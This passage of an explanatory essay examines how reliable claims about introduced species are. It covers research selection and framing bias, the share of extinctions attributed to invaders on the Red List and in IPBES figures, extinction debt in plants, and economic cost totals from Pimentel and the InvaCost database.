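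Suppose that 1,000 species have each established themselves in five regions, and that 100 of them do harm in one region each. Then 10% of the species are harmful, but only 100 of the 5,000 populations are, or 2%. A global database would list 10% of the species as harmful, but a manager who has found one of these populations, and knows nothing else about it, should start from a 2% chance that it is harmful. Managers can also underestimate the risk, since a species that has done no harm in one country may do damage in another where conditions differ.

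A count of species also ignores how severe the harm is. Haubrock and colleagues ask whether an introduced predator has a significant impact if it eats some native animals without reducing their population. A low threshold for harm would put this predator on the same list as the brown tree snake, so anyone estimating the share of harmful species has to state the threshold used. The IPBES report links 218 invasive species to documented local extinctions, about 6% of those with documented harm and 0.6% of all established introduced species.

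It can also be hard to tell whether an introduced species caused the harm. In *Conceptual and Ethical Considerations in Invasion Science* (2025), Haubrock, Parker and colleagues note that many ecosystems had no consistent monitoring before an introduced species arrived, and that its discovery often leads ecologists to watch the place more closely. If they then find that native species are declining, they may have no earlier data to show whether the decline began before the introduced species arrived. They could wrongly blame that species, or miss damage it had already done.

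### Which species do ecologists study?

Ecologists seem to start with the species that look most harmful. In *The biodiversity impacts of non-native species should not be extrapolated*, Guerin, Martín-Forés and colleagues (2018) went back to the original studies behind two prominent meta-analyses of introduced plants and recorded why the researchers in each study had chosen their species.

Vilà and colleagues published one of these meta-analyses in 2011. It pools about 200 studies and found that introduced plants, on average, reduce the local diversity of native plants. Guerin and colleagues could read 198 of the studies. In 70% of them, the researchers had chosen a plant that they already knew or suspected to have major impacts or regarded as a problem. In another 13% the plant was dominant where they worked or more widely. Only 16% had picked the species for more incidental reasons or were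 neutral about its effects. (The remaining 1% turned out to be about native plants.)

The other meta-analysis, by Sara Kuebbing and Martin Nuñez (2016), concluded that introduced plants harm native neighbours more than they harm other introduced plants. It draws on 117 papers, 44% of which studied no introduced species. In 65% of the rest, the researchers had chosen an introduced plant they already considered a serious problem. In 16% they had chosen one that was locally dominant or widely invasive, and in 19% they had chosen one more incidentally.

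The invented country from the previous section shows how such choices can skew an average. It has 1,000 established introduced species, of which 100 are pests. Suppose each pest cuts the abundance of native plants by 50% where it grows and the other 900 species have no effect. If ecologists study 60 of the pests and 20 of the others, 75% of the species they study are pests, compared with 10% of all introduced species. The average loss is 37.5% in their studies but 5% across all 1,000 species. Even a perfect meta-analysis of those 80 species would still give 37.5%.

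What ecologists choose to measure can also skew the results. Guerin and colleagues observe that studies tend to record the losses people expect, such as a fall in native plant diversity, and may miss benefits such as shelter for native animals. The results also depend on the size of the area studied. Researchers commonly find negative effects in very small plots but weaker or even positive effects on overall diversity across whole regions.

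In a 2018 reply, Kuebbing and Nuñez argued, by Guerin's account, that few of the unstudied species are likely to prove beneficial, so the average effect should remain negative. The invented country fits their argument, since its 5% loss is still a negative effect. But that loss is less than a seventh of the loss in the published studies, so the example also supports Guerin's warning about generalising from those studies.

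Guerin replied that the original paper had never claimed the average effect was zero or positive, or proposed an end to meta-analysis. Its point was that harm averaged across notorious plants is no reason to assume that a particular unstudied plant is a problem. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kuebbing and Nuñez defend a claim about the average introduced plant, while Guerin's point is about judging individual plants, which is what managers usually have to do.

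One of their arguments does answer the objection directly. In their data, plants classed as "naturalised" had much the same effects as plants classed as invasive. If plants without a bad reputation do as much damage as notorious ones, studying the notorious ones distorts the average very little. Guerin doubts the comparison because the labels came from the original studies, and many of the "naturalised" plants may have been widespread enough to count as invasive. A better test would compare the effects of plants that researchers happened to study with those of plants they chose because they were known problems.

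Guerin's evidence concerns plants, and it doesn't undermine findings about the species that ecologists did study. Cheatgrass fuels fires regardless of why researchers chose to study it. The bias matters when someone generalizes from well-known invaders to introduced species as a whole. In the earlier example, it makes the lower part of the 9.5% to 47% range more plausible than the upper part.

### Do alarming introductions go with alarming results?

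Ecologists could also skew the evidence if they expect introduced species to outcompete native ones and interpret ambiguous data accordingly. In *A systematic review of context bias in invasion biology* (2017), Warren, King and colleagues looked for this bias in research on competition between invasive and native species. Their 2014 search found 1,349 articles, and they kept the 651 that tested or observed competition and reported a result.

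They recorded whether each article opened with "boilerplate", a stock passage about the damage that invasive species do, or with ecological theory or the biology of the species. About 68% opened with boilerplate. In 53.8% of the articles, researchers reported that the invader was the better competitor, and in 7.5% that the native was. Results were mixed in 28.9%, and 9.8% found no appreciable effect either way.

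Over the whole period, articles that opened with a boilerplate warning were no more likely than the others to report that the invader had won. Excluding mixed and null results, the invader won in 87.4% of the articles with the warning and 88.0% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A comparison of methods had a different result. Invaders won in 92.4% of observational studies, in which researchers compare what is already growing or living in a place, and in 85.9% of experiments. Observations leave more room for interpretation, so Warren and colleagues took the gap as a sign of bias against invaders. But the gap may instead exist because researchers choose to observe places that an invader has already taken over, while an experimenter can start both species on equal terms. Even if bias explains the whole gap, the gap is only 6.5 percentage points, and invaders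 still won most of the experiments that had a clear winner.

However, experiments do not remove the bias in the choice of species. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may test vigorous invaders against weak natives, and that their own search term, "invasive", probably favoured aggressive species. The 87% is therefore not the share of introduced species that outcompete natives. An introduced species can also outcompete one native without doing harm, since the native may remain common elsewhere.

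The signs of bias weakened over time. Boilerplate openings peaked at about 75% of articles in 2006 and 2007 and fell to about 45% by 2014. The proportion of observational studies in which the invader won also fell between 2001 and 2014, while the proportion in experiments hardly changed. Warren and colleagues suggest that criticism published between 2003 and 2005 helped researchers correct the bias. The timing fits, but they could not separate the effect of the criticism from that of other changes in the field.

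One trend they report makes the result about openings less reassuring. Among articles that opened with theory or biology, the share in which the invader won fell by about 1.4 percentage points a year, while among those that opened with boilerplate it stayed almost level. The two groups look alike over the whole period, but they may have differed by the end. Perhaps the researchers who dropped the boilerplate also became more willing to report that natives had won, or perhaps they were studying different species.

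Serino and Marvier (2018), in *Limited evidence of bias in non-native animal research of the past decade*, checked more directly for slanted reporting. They compared the results sections of 74 articles from 2006, 2011 and 2016 on how introduced animals affect native species with what the articles' abstracts emphasised. In all three years, as many abstracts overemphasised positive findings as negative ones, whereas biased researchers would be expected to play up the negative effects and play down the positive ones.

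They did find some publication bias, since articles with more consistently negative results tended to appear in more prestigious journals. Someone who reads only those journals would get a gloomier picture than someone who reads everything. Researchers also called most of the animals "invasive" whether or not the study had found a negative effect. Serino and Marvier's comparison covers only the step from results to abstract, so it can't reveal bias in the choice of animals or the design of the studies, and it leaves out unpublished studies. Warren and colleagues didn't account for unpublished studies either, but they point out that 38.7% of the articles in their sample reported mixed results or no effect, which suggests that such findings do get published.

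### The quarrel over 300 articles

In *Systematic and persistent bias against introduced species* (2024), the critics Pereyra, de la Barra and colleagues took a random sample of 300 articles on the ecological effects of introduced species and scored how each presented them. They scored 66% as negative (presenting the species only as a conservation problem), 33% as neutral (an ecological phenomenon) and 1% as positive (a conservation opportunity).

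A lopsided score alone wouldn't prove bias, because the introduced species ecologists write about might really be harmful. Pereyra and colleagues therefore checked whether negative framing was more common for species that the conservation community considers harmful. Negative framing was no more common for those species, and it was common across groups of species, regions, journals and years. They concluded that researchers persistently regard introduced species as harmful, and that this bias "raises questions about the validity of the claims made about them".

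Simberloff and colleagues replied in the same journal under an almost identical title. They objected to the scoring, which two of the original paper's authors had done, with a third stepping in when the two disagreed. The criteria seemed reasonable to Simberloff's group, but "conservation problem" and "conservation opportunity" are open to interpretation, and the scorers' disagreements show that honest readers can understand the same paragraph differently.

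Simberloff and colleagues also objected that the scorers had read only the introductions, and they were not surprised that most of these were negative. Researchers use an introduction partly to explain why their study was worth doing, and for both scientists and the public the reason is often possible damage. Discussions and conclusions are often more nuanced.

Simberloff and colleagues also complained that Pereyra and colleagues had attacked a view invasion biologists don't hold, that all introduced species are invasive. The field has long used "invasive" for only some of them, but its prevailing attitude is that all introduced species are potentially harmful. Simberloff and colleagues compare this with the way doctors treat skin lesions that seldom turn into cancer. They think this attitude, which Pereyra and colleagues consider ideological, is based on research, and they cite the IPBES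 report as proof of a scientific consensus.

The objection to the scoring weakens the comparison with harm more than it weakens the 66% figure. Different readers might have arrived at 55% or 75%, but they are very unlikely to have found that most articles were positive. Random scoring errors, however, tend to make any correlation look weaker, so they could have hidden it if negative framing really were somewhat more common for harmful species. The measure of harm could also have hidden this, because a species with a bad reputation worldwide may be harmless where a particular study took place.

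Researchers' need to justify their studies is a good explanation of why so many papers' introductions were negative, but it also partly supports the critics. If researchers warn about harmful and harmless species alike for this reason, readers learn little about a particular species from the warning. Someone who treats opening paragraphs as evidence of damage will overestimate the damage.

Citing the IPBES report is a less convincing answer to the charge of bias, because the report would probably share any bias in the studies it draws on. Government approval doesn't remove that bias. The report can still show that many introduced species do serious harm, because that conclusion doesn't require a representative sample.

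*Words matter* (Golebie, van Riper and colleagues, 2022) found even more negative framing. It reviewed 278 articles on introduced species in American waters, published from 2008 to 2018, and found that 81.3% highlighted negative risks and impacts. But the search was for articles about management, and researchers who write about controlling a species usually consider it a problem. Word choice also broadly followed the stage of invasion, so the vocabulary, at least, reflects some facts about the species. Researchers mostly wrote "invasive", but in studies of the early stages "non-native" was the most common term.

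These counts of framing did not test the measurements in the articles. A researcher may open with a stock warning and then count seedlings accurately. The best evidence on whether articles with warnings report different findings is still Warren and colleagues' comparison, which found no overall difference. That comparison covers only competition and ends in 2014.

### What researchers stand to gain

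Pereyra and colleagues blame ideology for researchers framing harmless species as threats, but money and careers could lead researchers with no hostility to introduced species to do the same. Haubrock, Parker and colleagues discuss this in a 2025 paper in *BioScience*, the journal that had carried the exchange between Pereyra and Simberloff. They are insiders who describe invasion science as a critical discipline. One of them, Martin Nuñez, also co-wrote the replies to Guerin and to Pereyra.

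Haubrock, Parker and colleagues worry that the field may perpetuate its own relevance. Research money is scarce and applicants have to show that their subject matters, so a biologist who wants to study an introduced crayfish has a better chance of funding if the crayfish is harmful. They think this pressure, along with the wish for professional recognition, may lead scientists to present invasions as a permanent or unsolvable problem without intending to mislead anyone.

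They see one symptom in the use of "invasive" for species without evidence that the label fits. Another is that researchers cite a well-known list, "100 of the World's Worst Invasive Alien Species", to stress the importance of the species they study. The list was never meant to be comprehensive, and 25 years later the impact of some species on it still has no empirical support. Repetition can make such claims seem established. One article assumes that a species is harmful, others cite it, and the number of citations starts to look like evidence. Managers may then spend money on a presumed threat instead of a proven one.

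This explanation of how a bias could arise is plausible, but it is not a measurement of bias. Haubrock, Parker and colleagues say that biological invasions are a real problem and acknowledge that the studies linking funding to framing come from related fields. They also argue that calling invasions unsolvable erodes public trust and hides the field's successes, and it gives a government little reason to pay for control. Researchers therefore also have some incentive not to exaggerate.

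Serino and Marvier's result on journals is the closest thing to direct evidence of such an incentive. If negative findings are easier to publish in prestigious journals, an ambitious ecologist has a reason to study species likely to produce them. But the result is a correlation across 74 articles. Editors may prefer bad news, or they may prefer large, clear effects, which researchers are more likely to find if they study the worst invaders.

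## How many extinctions have introduced species caused?

Whether a species is extinct is less open to interpretation than most kinds of harm, but the cause is much harder to establish, since often nobody observed the decline and several threats were acting at once. Ecologists using the same database have produced estimates of the share of extinctions involving introduced species that range from below 2% to above 60%.

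### The second-greatest threat

Conservationists often call introduced species the second-greatest threat to biodiversity, after habitat loss. The biologist E. O. Wilson gave that ranking in 1992, and Wilcove, Rothstein and colleagues supplied numbers for it in *Quantifying Threats to Species in the United States* (1998). They began with 2,490 imperilled American species (including some subspecies and separate populations), found information on threats for 1,880, and recorded which of five threats affected each of those.

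| Threat | Share of the 1,880 species affected |
|---|---:|
| Habitat loss | 85% |
| Introduced species | 49% |
| Pollution | 24% |
| Overexploitation, such as hunting | 17% |
| Disease | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one species can face several threats.

Wilcove and colleagues took their information from government listing notices, a survey of biologists and interviews with specialists. They warn that it usually reflects expert judgement, sometimes without any experiment or measurement to support it. They also could not separate current threats from past ones, or major threats from minor ones, so a plant slightly crowded by weeds counts the same as a bird whose chicks are being eaten by rats.

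The difference between counting every threat and counting only the main one matters a good deal for plants. Wilcove and colleagues found that introduced species affected 57% of imperilled plants. They compare this with earlier work by Schemske and colleagues, who recorded only the main threat to each of 98 protected American plants and blamed introduced species for 6.1%. The gap is also partly due to the small number of Hawaiian plants that had legal protection when Schemske's team did its count.

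Hawaii has a large effect on the overall ranking too. Introduced species threatened 99% of the 414 imperilled Hawaiian plants and 98% of the 42 imperilled Hawaiian birds, compared with 30% and 48% on the mainland. Without the Hawaiian plants and birds, 1,424 species remain. By the paper's percentages, introduced species affected about 33% of these and pollution about 32%, so the two are nearly tied for second place.

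The ranking doesn't automatically apply to other countries either. In *Threats to Vertebrate Species in China and the United States*, Li and Wilcove (2005) found that overexploitation was a more common threat in China than in the United States. Introduced species were apparently a less common one, though Li and Wilcove suspected that Chinese scientists had neglected them.

Wilcove and colleagues counted species in danger in one country, not extinctions. Publicity for the paper was less careful. The Environmental Defense Fund, where Wilcove worked, announced it in *From The Ecological X-Files*, subtitled "Proof That Aliens Are Destroying Endangered Species". Two years later, an ActionBioscience article (2000) said that 49% of the 1,880 species were "endangered because of" introduced species, though the paper had said only that introduced species affected them. By 2004, according to two ecologists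 at Stony Brook University, the paper had become the main source for the belief that invasive species are a leading cause of extinction.

### Under 2% or over half?

In *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?* (2004), the ecologists Gurevitch and Padilla re-examined the 930 species that Wilcove's team had classed as affected by introduced species. They found that each species faced an average of 2.5 types of threat. Only 4% of the 602 plants among them faced competition from introduced plants without also facing introduced grazing animals or direct damage to their habitat.

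Weeds and feral pigs tend to occur in the same damaged places. Gurevitch and Padilla therefore thought that the weeds might be doing little harm of their own, and that an exotic species might sometimes be "merely the bouquet at the funeral". Competition from introduced plants was the only threat to just 2 to 4% of the plants, and they argued that this share would be higher if such competition were a primary cause of decline. But a plant that faces both pigs and weeds can still decline mainly because of the weeds, so the data can't settle how much harm the weeds do.

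Gurevitch and Padilla also examined the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's worldwide database of species at risk. It contained 762 species that had died out through human activity in the past few centuries, and introduced species were listed as a cause for fewer than 2% of them. They accepted that some introduced species cause extinctions, citing the brown tree snake on Guam, but concluded that there was limited evidence that introduced species play a general and primary role in extinctions.

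Clavero and García-Berthou soon undermined the 2% figure. They showed in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions* (2005) that the searchable field for threats was blank for 723 of the 762 extinct species, including all 129 birds. Gurevitch and Padilla had in effect counted each blank as an extinction in which introduced species played no part.

Information about causes was often elsewhere in the entry. According to the text of its entry, the robust white-eye, a bird of Lord Howe Island off Australia, was common before 1918 and collapsed after black rats arrived. Clavero and García-Berthou read the entries one by one and found a cause for 170 of the 680 extinct animals. Introduced species were among the causes in 91 of these cases (54%) and the only cause in 34. Habitat destruction was a cause in 82 and hunting or gathering in 77.

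The 54% leaves out 510 animals whose cause of extinction is unknown, so it is a good estimate for all 680 only if those animals died out for similar reasons. The share for all 680 could be anywhere from 13%, if introduced species had no part in the 510 unexplained extinctions, to 88%, if they had a part in all of them. The known cases may well be atypical, because naturalists could more easily spot the cause when rats had just landed on a small island than when a beetle disappeared from a forest that people were also clearing.

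The same year, the philosopher Mark Sagoff made a narrower claim. He accepted that introduced predators had caused extinctions in certain lakes and other small, island-like places, but saw no evidence that introduced species, especially plants, were a significant cause of extinction elsewhere. Clavero and García-Berthou's count is consistent with this claim, because they counted only animals and did not separate islands from continents.

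By 2017 the Red List had much fuller records, which included 935 plants and animals that had died out since 1500 or survived only in captivity or cultivation. Pyšek and colleagues report that introduced species were a listed cause for 261 of the 782 animals and 39 of the 153 plants. This made them the most frequent cause in both groups, ahead of hunting, harvesting and agriculture.

Native species were a listed cause for only 21 of the animals and 7 of the plants, and they were never the only cause listed. For instance, hunters killed the sea otters that ate purple sea urchins, and the urchins then multiplied and destroyed much of the kelp that Steller's sea cow fed on. People also hunted the sea cow.

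For extinctions, unlike many milder effects, the records strongly support the view that a species' origin matters. The comparison may be a little unfair to introduced species, since any animal that couldn't survive the local predators had probably died out long before 1500. But defenders of invasion biology use largely the same evolutionary argument to explain why origin matters.

### "Contributed to" and "caused"

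Even in 2017, 461 of the 935 extinct species had no listed cause. The same records can therefore be used to reach four different answers, depending on whether the total includes these species and whether the count includes extinctions that introduced species contributed to but did not cause alone.

| | Share of all 935 extinctions | Share of the 474 with a listed cause |
|---|---:|---:|
| Introduced species were one cause (300 extinctions) | 32% | 63% |
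| Introduced species were the only listed cause (126 extinctions) | 13% | 27% |

The best-known figures now come from the IPBES report. Roy and colleagues write in its summary that invasive species contributed, alone or with other factors, to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. The 60% is close to the 63% in the table, so it probably leaves out extinctions with no known cause.

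The report's wording varies. Its chapter *Impacts of invasive alien species on nature, nature's contributions to people*, by Bacher, Galil and colleagues, calls invasive species a significant factor that "directly or indirectly caused" 60% of documented extinctions. This is a count of contributing causes, so it doesn't imply that 60% of the lost species would still be alive if nobody had introduced anything, though a reader could easily take it that way.

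Suppose there are 10,000 birds of some species on an island. Farmers clear most of the forest, which leaves 500 birds, and introduced cats eat those. If the species could have survived either the clearing or the cats alone, both were necessary for the extinction. A count of contributing causes would attribute the extinction to both farming and cats, while a count of sole causes would attribute it to neither. Now suppose the last 500 birds would have starved anyway, and the cats only killed them sooner. The Red List entry might look the same, with both habitat loss and invasive species listed, even though removing the cats would not have saved the birds.

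Most people who ask this question want to know how many extinctions would not have happened without introduced species. If experts have assigned the causes correctly, the answer is between 16% of extinctions, where the IPBES figures list introduced species as the only cause, and 60%, where they list them as at least one cause. Nobody can narrow that range much without knowing how each population was doing before the invader arrived.

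The most recent reanalysis, *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026), gives lower figures. Introduced species were linked to 338 of the 981 extinct species on the 2023 Red List, or 34%. Peh and Bird counted introduced species as the sole cause only if the entry treated their role as confirmed or highly likely, and found 84 such cases, or 9%. The 2017 records had 126, even though the list was shorter then. The number probably fell because the standard of evidence was stricter.

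Peh and Bird attribute the other 66% of extinctions to factors unrelated to invasive species. This seems to repeat the mistake of 2004. They searched for species linked to invaders, so the remainder would include every species whose extinction has no known cause, and they say the cause is known for only about a quarter of extinctions. They also misreport Clavero and García-Berthou's result as 25%, but that figure was the share of extinct animals with any known cause.

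They propose that ecologists use structural equation models, which estimate direct and indirect effects within a network of causes, to separate the influence of invaders from that of habitat loss or climate change. This could help with living species that are being monitored, but it can do little to explain older extinctions, such as that of a bird that disappeared in 1850.

The Red List also covers only a small fraction of species. According to *This is the way the world ends*, assessors have evaluated 27,363 of more than 7 million invertebrate species. The true number of extinctions is therefore probably far higher than 981, but including the missing cases could raise or lower the share that involves introduced species.

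### Islands, lakes and predators

Whatever the total, most of these extinctions occurred on islands. Roy and colleagues report that islands account for 90% of the global extinctions attributed mainly to invasive species. Peh and Bird put the share at 91% for extinctions caused solely by invaders, and 70% of these sole-cause extinctions were in Oceania.

Bacher and colleagues explain that the species driven extinct tend to have small ranges that they cannot leave, such as a single island, mountain range or isolated lake. For example, black rats are the only documented cause of the extinction of two rice rat species found nowhere but the Galápagos. On a continent, the rice rats might have survived somewhere the black rats had not reached.

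A few species also did a large share of the damage. Molluscs make up 51% of the extinctions that Peh and Bird attribute to introduced species alone, largely because of one predatory snail, the rosy wolfsnail. People introduced it to Pacific islands to control the giant African land snail, another introduced species, and the wolfsnail wiped out 51 native tree snail species in under ten years. Peh and Bird also cite an estimate that introduced rodents and cats contributed to 44% of modern extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles.

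Most of the worst invaders are predators. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* links invasive species to the loss of 82 bird species and 70 subspecies. Predation contributed to 117 cases, habitat damage to 31, disease to 29 and competition to only 6. A predator can keep killing a rare prey species while living on a more common one, whereas a native species facing a competitor often still does better than it in part of the habitat.

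Disease is a smaller cause overall but severe in particular places. It threatened 23 of the imperilled American birds that Gurevitch and Padilla examined, and all those threatened by introduced pathogens lived in Hawaii. Elsewhere, the chytrid fungus has spread among amphibians, and Peh and Bird say it affects more threatened species than any other invader.

Lakes are like islands in that their fish cannot leave. After people introduced the Nile perch to Lake Victoria in the 1960s, about 300 species of cichlid, a family of small fish, disappeared. Peh and Bird call this the largest recent extinction of vertebrates. But Gurevitch and Padilla point out that the cichlids had probably been declining since the 1920s, when railways and erosion began to damage the lake. Later, nutrients from sewage and other sources cut visibility in the water from 8 metres to 1.5 and left parts of the lake without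 oxygen, which removing the perch would not have reversed. The case belongs in any count of extinctions to which an introduced species contributed, but nobody knows how many of the cichlids would have survived the pollution alone.

The extinction record is very different in the sea. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* counts only 20 marine species listed as extinct on the Red List, and Gurevitch and Padilla found no marine extinction that anyone had attributed to an introduced species. They suggest that marine habitats are so large and connected that a species lost from one bay can return from another.

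Local extinctions are much more common. Bacher and colleagues count 1,215 cases in which an invasive species eliminated a native population from some area. These involved 255 native species, and 282 were in the sea. Introduced vertebrates caused about half of the total and introduced plants 15%. A count of global extinctions alone would miss nearly all of this damage. Readers would greatly overestimate it, though, if they saw the figure of 1,215 extinctions without the word "local".

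This pattern limits how well the worldwide percentages predict the effect of a particular introduced species. They are a good reason to keep rats and predatory snails off an island with unique birds and snails, but they give little reason to expect a new shrub on the mainland to cause extinctions.

### Are plants different?

The evidence that introduced plants cause extinctions is much weaker than the evidence for introduced animals. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, found no conclusive case of a native plant dying out solely because of introduced plants. Introduced plants were one of several causes of extinction for five plants on the Red List. In the 2017 records, introduced species of any kind were a cause of 39 plant extinctions, so animals such as goats and pigs probably did most of the damage to plants.

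Large numbers of introduced plants don't seem to be enough to cause extinctions quickly. Peh and Bird report that nearly 20% of North America's vascular plants (those with internal tissue for carrying water) are introduced species that have become established, and that there is little or no evidence that any native species has died out as a result. They also report very few recorded losses in New Zealand, where the flora is well studied.

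Defenders reply that plants die out slowly. A tree can live for centuries after its seedlings stop surviving, and seeds can lie in the soil for decades. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for future losses that past damage has already made inevitable.

Suppose an introduced grass stops every seedling of some native tree from growing, and 2% of the adult trees die each year. If there are 10,000 trees at the start, the number left after $t$ years is

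$$N_t = 10{,}000 \times 0.98^t$$

After 100 years about 1,300 trees would still be standing, and botanists would record no extinction. The last tree would die after roughly 450 years. Most introduced plants arrived too recently for an extinction this slow to have happened yet.

Downey and Richardson divide the path to extinction into six thresholds. It begins when plants at some sites die faster than their offspring replace them, passes through the loss of whole local populations, and ends with global extinction. They found that introduced plants had pushed native species past several of the earlier thresholds but had not, on their own, pushed any past the last two. Among 196 Red List species threatened by introduced plants, those plants were one of the main threats to 104 and the only known threat to 17.

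There is also some direct evidence of a debt. Peh and Bird cite studies in which native plants left fewer seeds in the soil where acacias had invaded, and in which woodland herbs produced fewer seeds near an invasive honeysuckle. Gilbert and Levine (2013) combined field measurements with a model of a Californian landscape that European grasses had invaded. The native plants survived in small patches of poor soil. The grasses had shrunk these patches and made it harder for seeds to travel between them. As a result, a native could be on course for extinction but take hundreds of years to disappear.

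The argument's weakness is that it is compatible with almost any lack of extinctions. If a plant is still common a century after an invasion, a defender can always say that extinction will take another century. Peh and Bird write that the risk to plants is "greatly underestimated", but they also say that nobody can estimate the time lags, and without such an estimate the size of the underestimate is unknown. Sax and Gaines, who study plant invasions on islands, list the time to extinction among the main research gaps.

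Ecologists can test for an extinction debt in a particular native plant by checking whether it is still replacing itself. There is no debt if young plants survive in enough places to make up for the adults that die; otherwise the population is at risk even if it looks healthy. A smaller seed bank at invaded sites is inconclusive, because the species may be doing well elsewhere or may need only a fraction of its seeds. The possibility of a debt is a good reason not to treat the lack of plant extinctions as proof of safety, but it doesn't justify counting predicted extinctions as if they had already happened.

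### Do introductions add more species than they remove?

The critics also argue, as Davis and colleagues did in 2011, that introductions almost always raise the number of species in a region. For plants this is often true. According to IPBES's *Biological invasions on islands*, introduced plants outnumber native ones on more than a quarter of islands. If few native plants have died out on such an island, its number of plant species has more than doubled.

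Whether that counts as a gain depends on the area considered. Imagine three islands, each with ten plant species that grow nowhere else. People bring the same five mainland weeds to all three, and each island loses two of its native species.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Species on each island | 10 | 13 |
| Species on the three islands together | 30 | 29 |
| Island species left in the world | 30 | 24 |

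Each island now has three more species, but the world has six fewer, because the weeds already grew on the mainland. The islands have also become more alike, which ecologists call "biotic homogenization". Gurevitch and Padilla, who doubted that invaders were a major cause of extinction, still rejected the idea that five widespread newcomers could make up for the loss of five species found nowhere else.

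Critics can fairly answer that this is a judgement about which species matter. Someone who cares mainly about how many kinds of plant grow on an island could regard the change as an improvement. But a regional count cannot show that the world's biodiversity is safe. It is also weak evidence about a single meadow, where a dense invader may crowd out several natives that remain common a kilometre away.

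Chris Thomas and Georgina Palmer tested the argument in Britain in *Non-native plants add to the British flora without negative consequences for native diversity* (2015). They used a national countryside survey that recorded plants at 479 sites between 1990 and 2007. Native and introduced plants had changed in much the same way. Because most widespread plants are native, increases in ground cover by natives totaled more than nine times those by introduced plants. Native diversity also rose where introduced diversity rose. Thomas and Palmer concluded that introduced plants were not slowly excluding natives and did not threaten Britain's plant diversity.

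Philip Hulme and colleagues disputed that conclusion in a reply in the same journal, maintaining that invasive plants are a significant threat to British plants. There are good reasons to doubt that the survey can rule this out. Most introduced plants are not invasive, so introduced plants could look harmless on average even if a few were displacing natives. Native and introduced diversity could also rise together because both benefit from the same conditions, such as a farmer using less fertiliser. And 17 years is short compared with the centuries an extinction debt might take to produce extinctions.

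The survey is still good evidence that introduced plants in general were not the main cause of change in the British countryside over those years, because native plants did no worse where introduced plants were increasing. But Britain has few plants that grow nowhere else, so we can't infer much from the survey about Hawaii, where a plant that disappears from one valley may be extinct.

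## Are economic costs overstated and benefits left out?

Most harmful introduced species never drive anything extinct. They eat crops, block pipes or spread disease, and researchers can put a price on some of that damage. Carbon Brief gives the IPBES estimate of the total as $423 billion a year. Critics complain that such totals are built from weak estimates and leave out any good the same species do. Even if the estimates were sound, people could still mistake the total for the net loss.

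### Pimentel's rats

The ecologist David Pimentel and colleagues at Cornell University produced the first widely quoted totals. In *Environmental and Economic Costs of Nonindigenous Species in the United States* (2000), they put the cost to the country at $137 billion a year, and in a 2005 update they lowered this to about $120 billion. They estimated the yearly damage and control spending for each harmful group of species, then added up the results.

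Rats were among the largest items. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that the country had a billion rats on farms and another 250 million in towns, and assumed that each destroyed $15 worth of grain and other goods a year:

$$1.25 \text{ billion} \times \$15 \approx \$19 \text{ billion}$$

Rat damage makes up about 16% of the 2005 total, but neither the farm nor the town rat count came from a national survey. The farm count started from Pimentel's unpublished figure of one rat for every five chickens on poultry farms, and the town count assumed one rat per person. If each rat destroys $5 worth of goods instead of $15, the estimated rat damage falls to about $6 billion and the national total falls by a tenth. Rats certainly eat a lot of grain, but this calculation doesn't reliably estimate how much.

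In 2001, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the worldwide cost of invasive species at $1.4 trillion per year. They added up costs for six countries, got about $240 per person per year, and multiplied by the world's population. This assumes that people everywhere lose as much as people in those six countries. Defenders of the field no longer rely on these estimates. *Recent advances in availability and synthesis of the economic costs*, a review of the work that replaced them, describes the earlier estimates as often based on unsupported extrapolations, unrealistic assumptions or undocumented sources.

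### What goes into InvaCost

The replacement is InvaCost, a public database of cost estimates published by others. Diagne, Leroy and colleagues describe how they built it in *InvaCost, a public database of the economic costs of biological invasions worldwide* (2020). They searched the scientific literature and the websites of governments, universities and charities, and asked specialists for material on countries where they had found little, such as China and Russia. One search returned 16,875 references, of which they judged 1,333 relevant.

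To qualify, a document had to give at least one cost in money, and the cost had to belong to invasive species alone, with "invasive" defined by spread. Studies that estimated only benefits did not qualify. The first version had 2,419 estimates from 849 sources, covering 343 species in 90 countries.

Diagne and colleagues then converted each estimate to 2017 US dollars:

$$C_e = \frac{M_V}{C_F} \times I_F$$

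Here $M_V$ is the cost in local currency, $C_F$ is the exchange rate in the year of the estimate, and $I_F$ is US inflation between that year and 2017. For example, a loss of 800 million pesos in 2000, at 8 pesos to the dollar, is $100 million at 2000 prices. US prices rose by about 42% between 2000 and 2017, so the database would record $142 million.

Each entry is also labeled as an observed cost, which somebody has incurred, or a potential cost, which is a prediction, such as what a beetle would do to orchards it hasn't reached yet. A second label distinguishes damage, such as ruined crops or medical bills, from management, which is money spent on keeping a species out, controlling it, removing it or studying it. A third shows whether an estimate was derived from field information or extrapolated with a computer model.

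Reliability is the label most relevant to the critics' complaint. Diagne and colleagues rated an estimate "high" if it came from a peer-reviewed article or an official report, or from another document that explained its sources and method. They say that the rating does not evaluate how realistic an estimate is. The $15 rat estimate would earn a "high" because it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The filter is useful for removing figures that nobody can trace, but it can still let through a guess if its source is traceable.

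### From 1,319 entries to a trillion dollars

Diagne, Leroy and colleagues (2021) used the database to estimate a global total in *High and rising economic costs of biological invasions worldwide*. They dropped 539 potential costs, then 531 entries of low reliability, then those with no known starting year. The remaining 1,319 entries add up to $1.288 trillion for 1970 to 2017, an average of $26.8 billion a year. Damage accounts for $892 billion of this and management for $66 billion. The rest did not fit clearly into either category.

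The total depends heavily on how long each cost lasted, which many sources omit. Diagne and colleagues cautiously counted such costs for a single year. For example, a weed reported in 1990 to cost ranchers $10 million a year, with no end date, would add $10 million to the total. If they had assumed that the loss continued until 2017, it would have added $280 million. When they made this assumption for every cost that could have recurred, their estimate for the year 2017 was $5.4 trillion, 33 times as high as the one they preferred. Neither estimate is based on data about how long the costs actually lasted.

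The estimate of total costs is more secure than the claim that costs are rising fast. Average recorded costs rose to $83.3 billion a year in the 2000s, then fell to $29.2 billion a year in 2010–2017. Diagne and colleagues attribute the fall to the delay before costs are published, which is plausible. They therefore fitted trends to the data without the most recent years and found that costs had roughly tripled every decade, reaching between $46.8 billion and $162.7 billion in 2017. However, they had assumed from the start that the true trend could not be downward, since the number of invasive species is growing. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate rising costs from rising interest in reporting them, and they advise readers to treat the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

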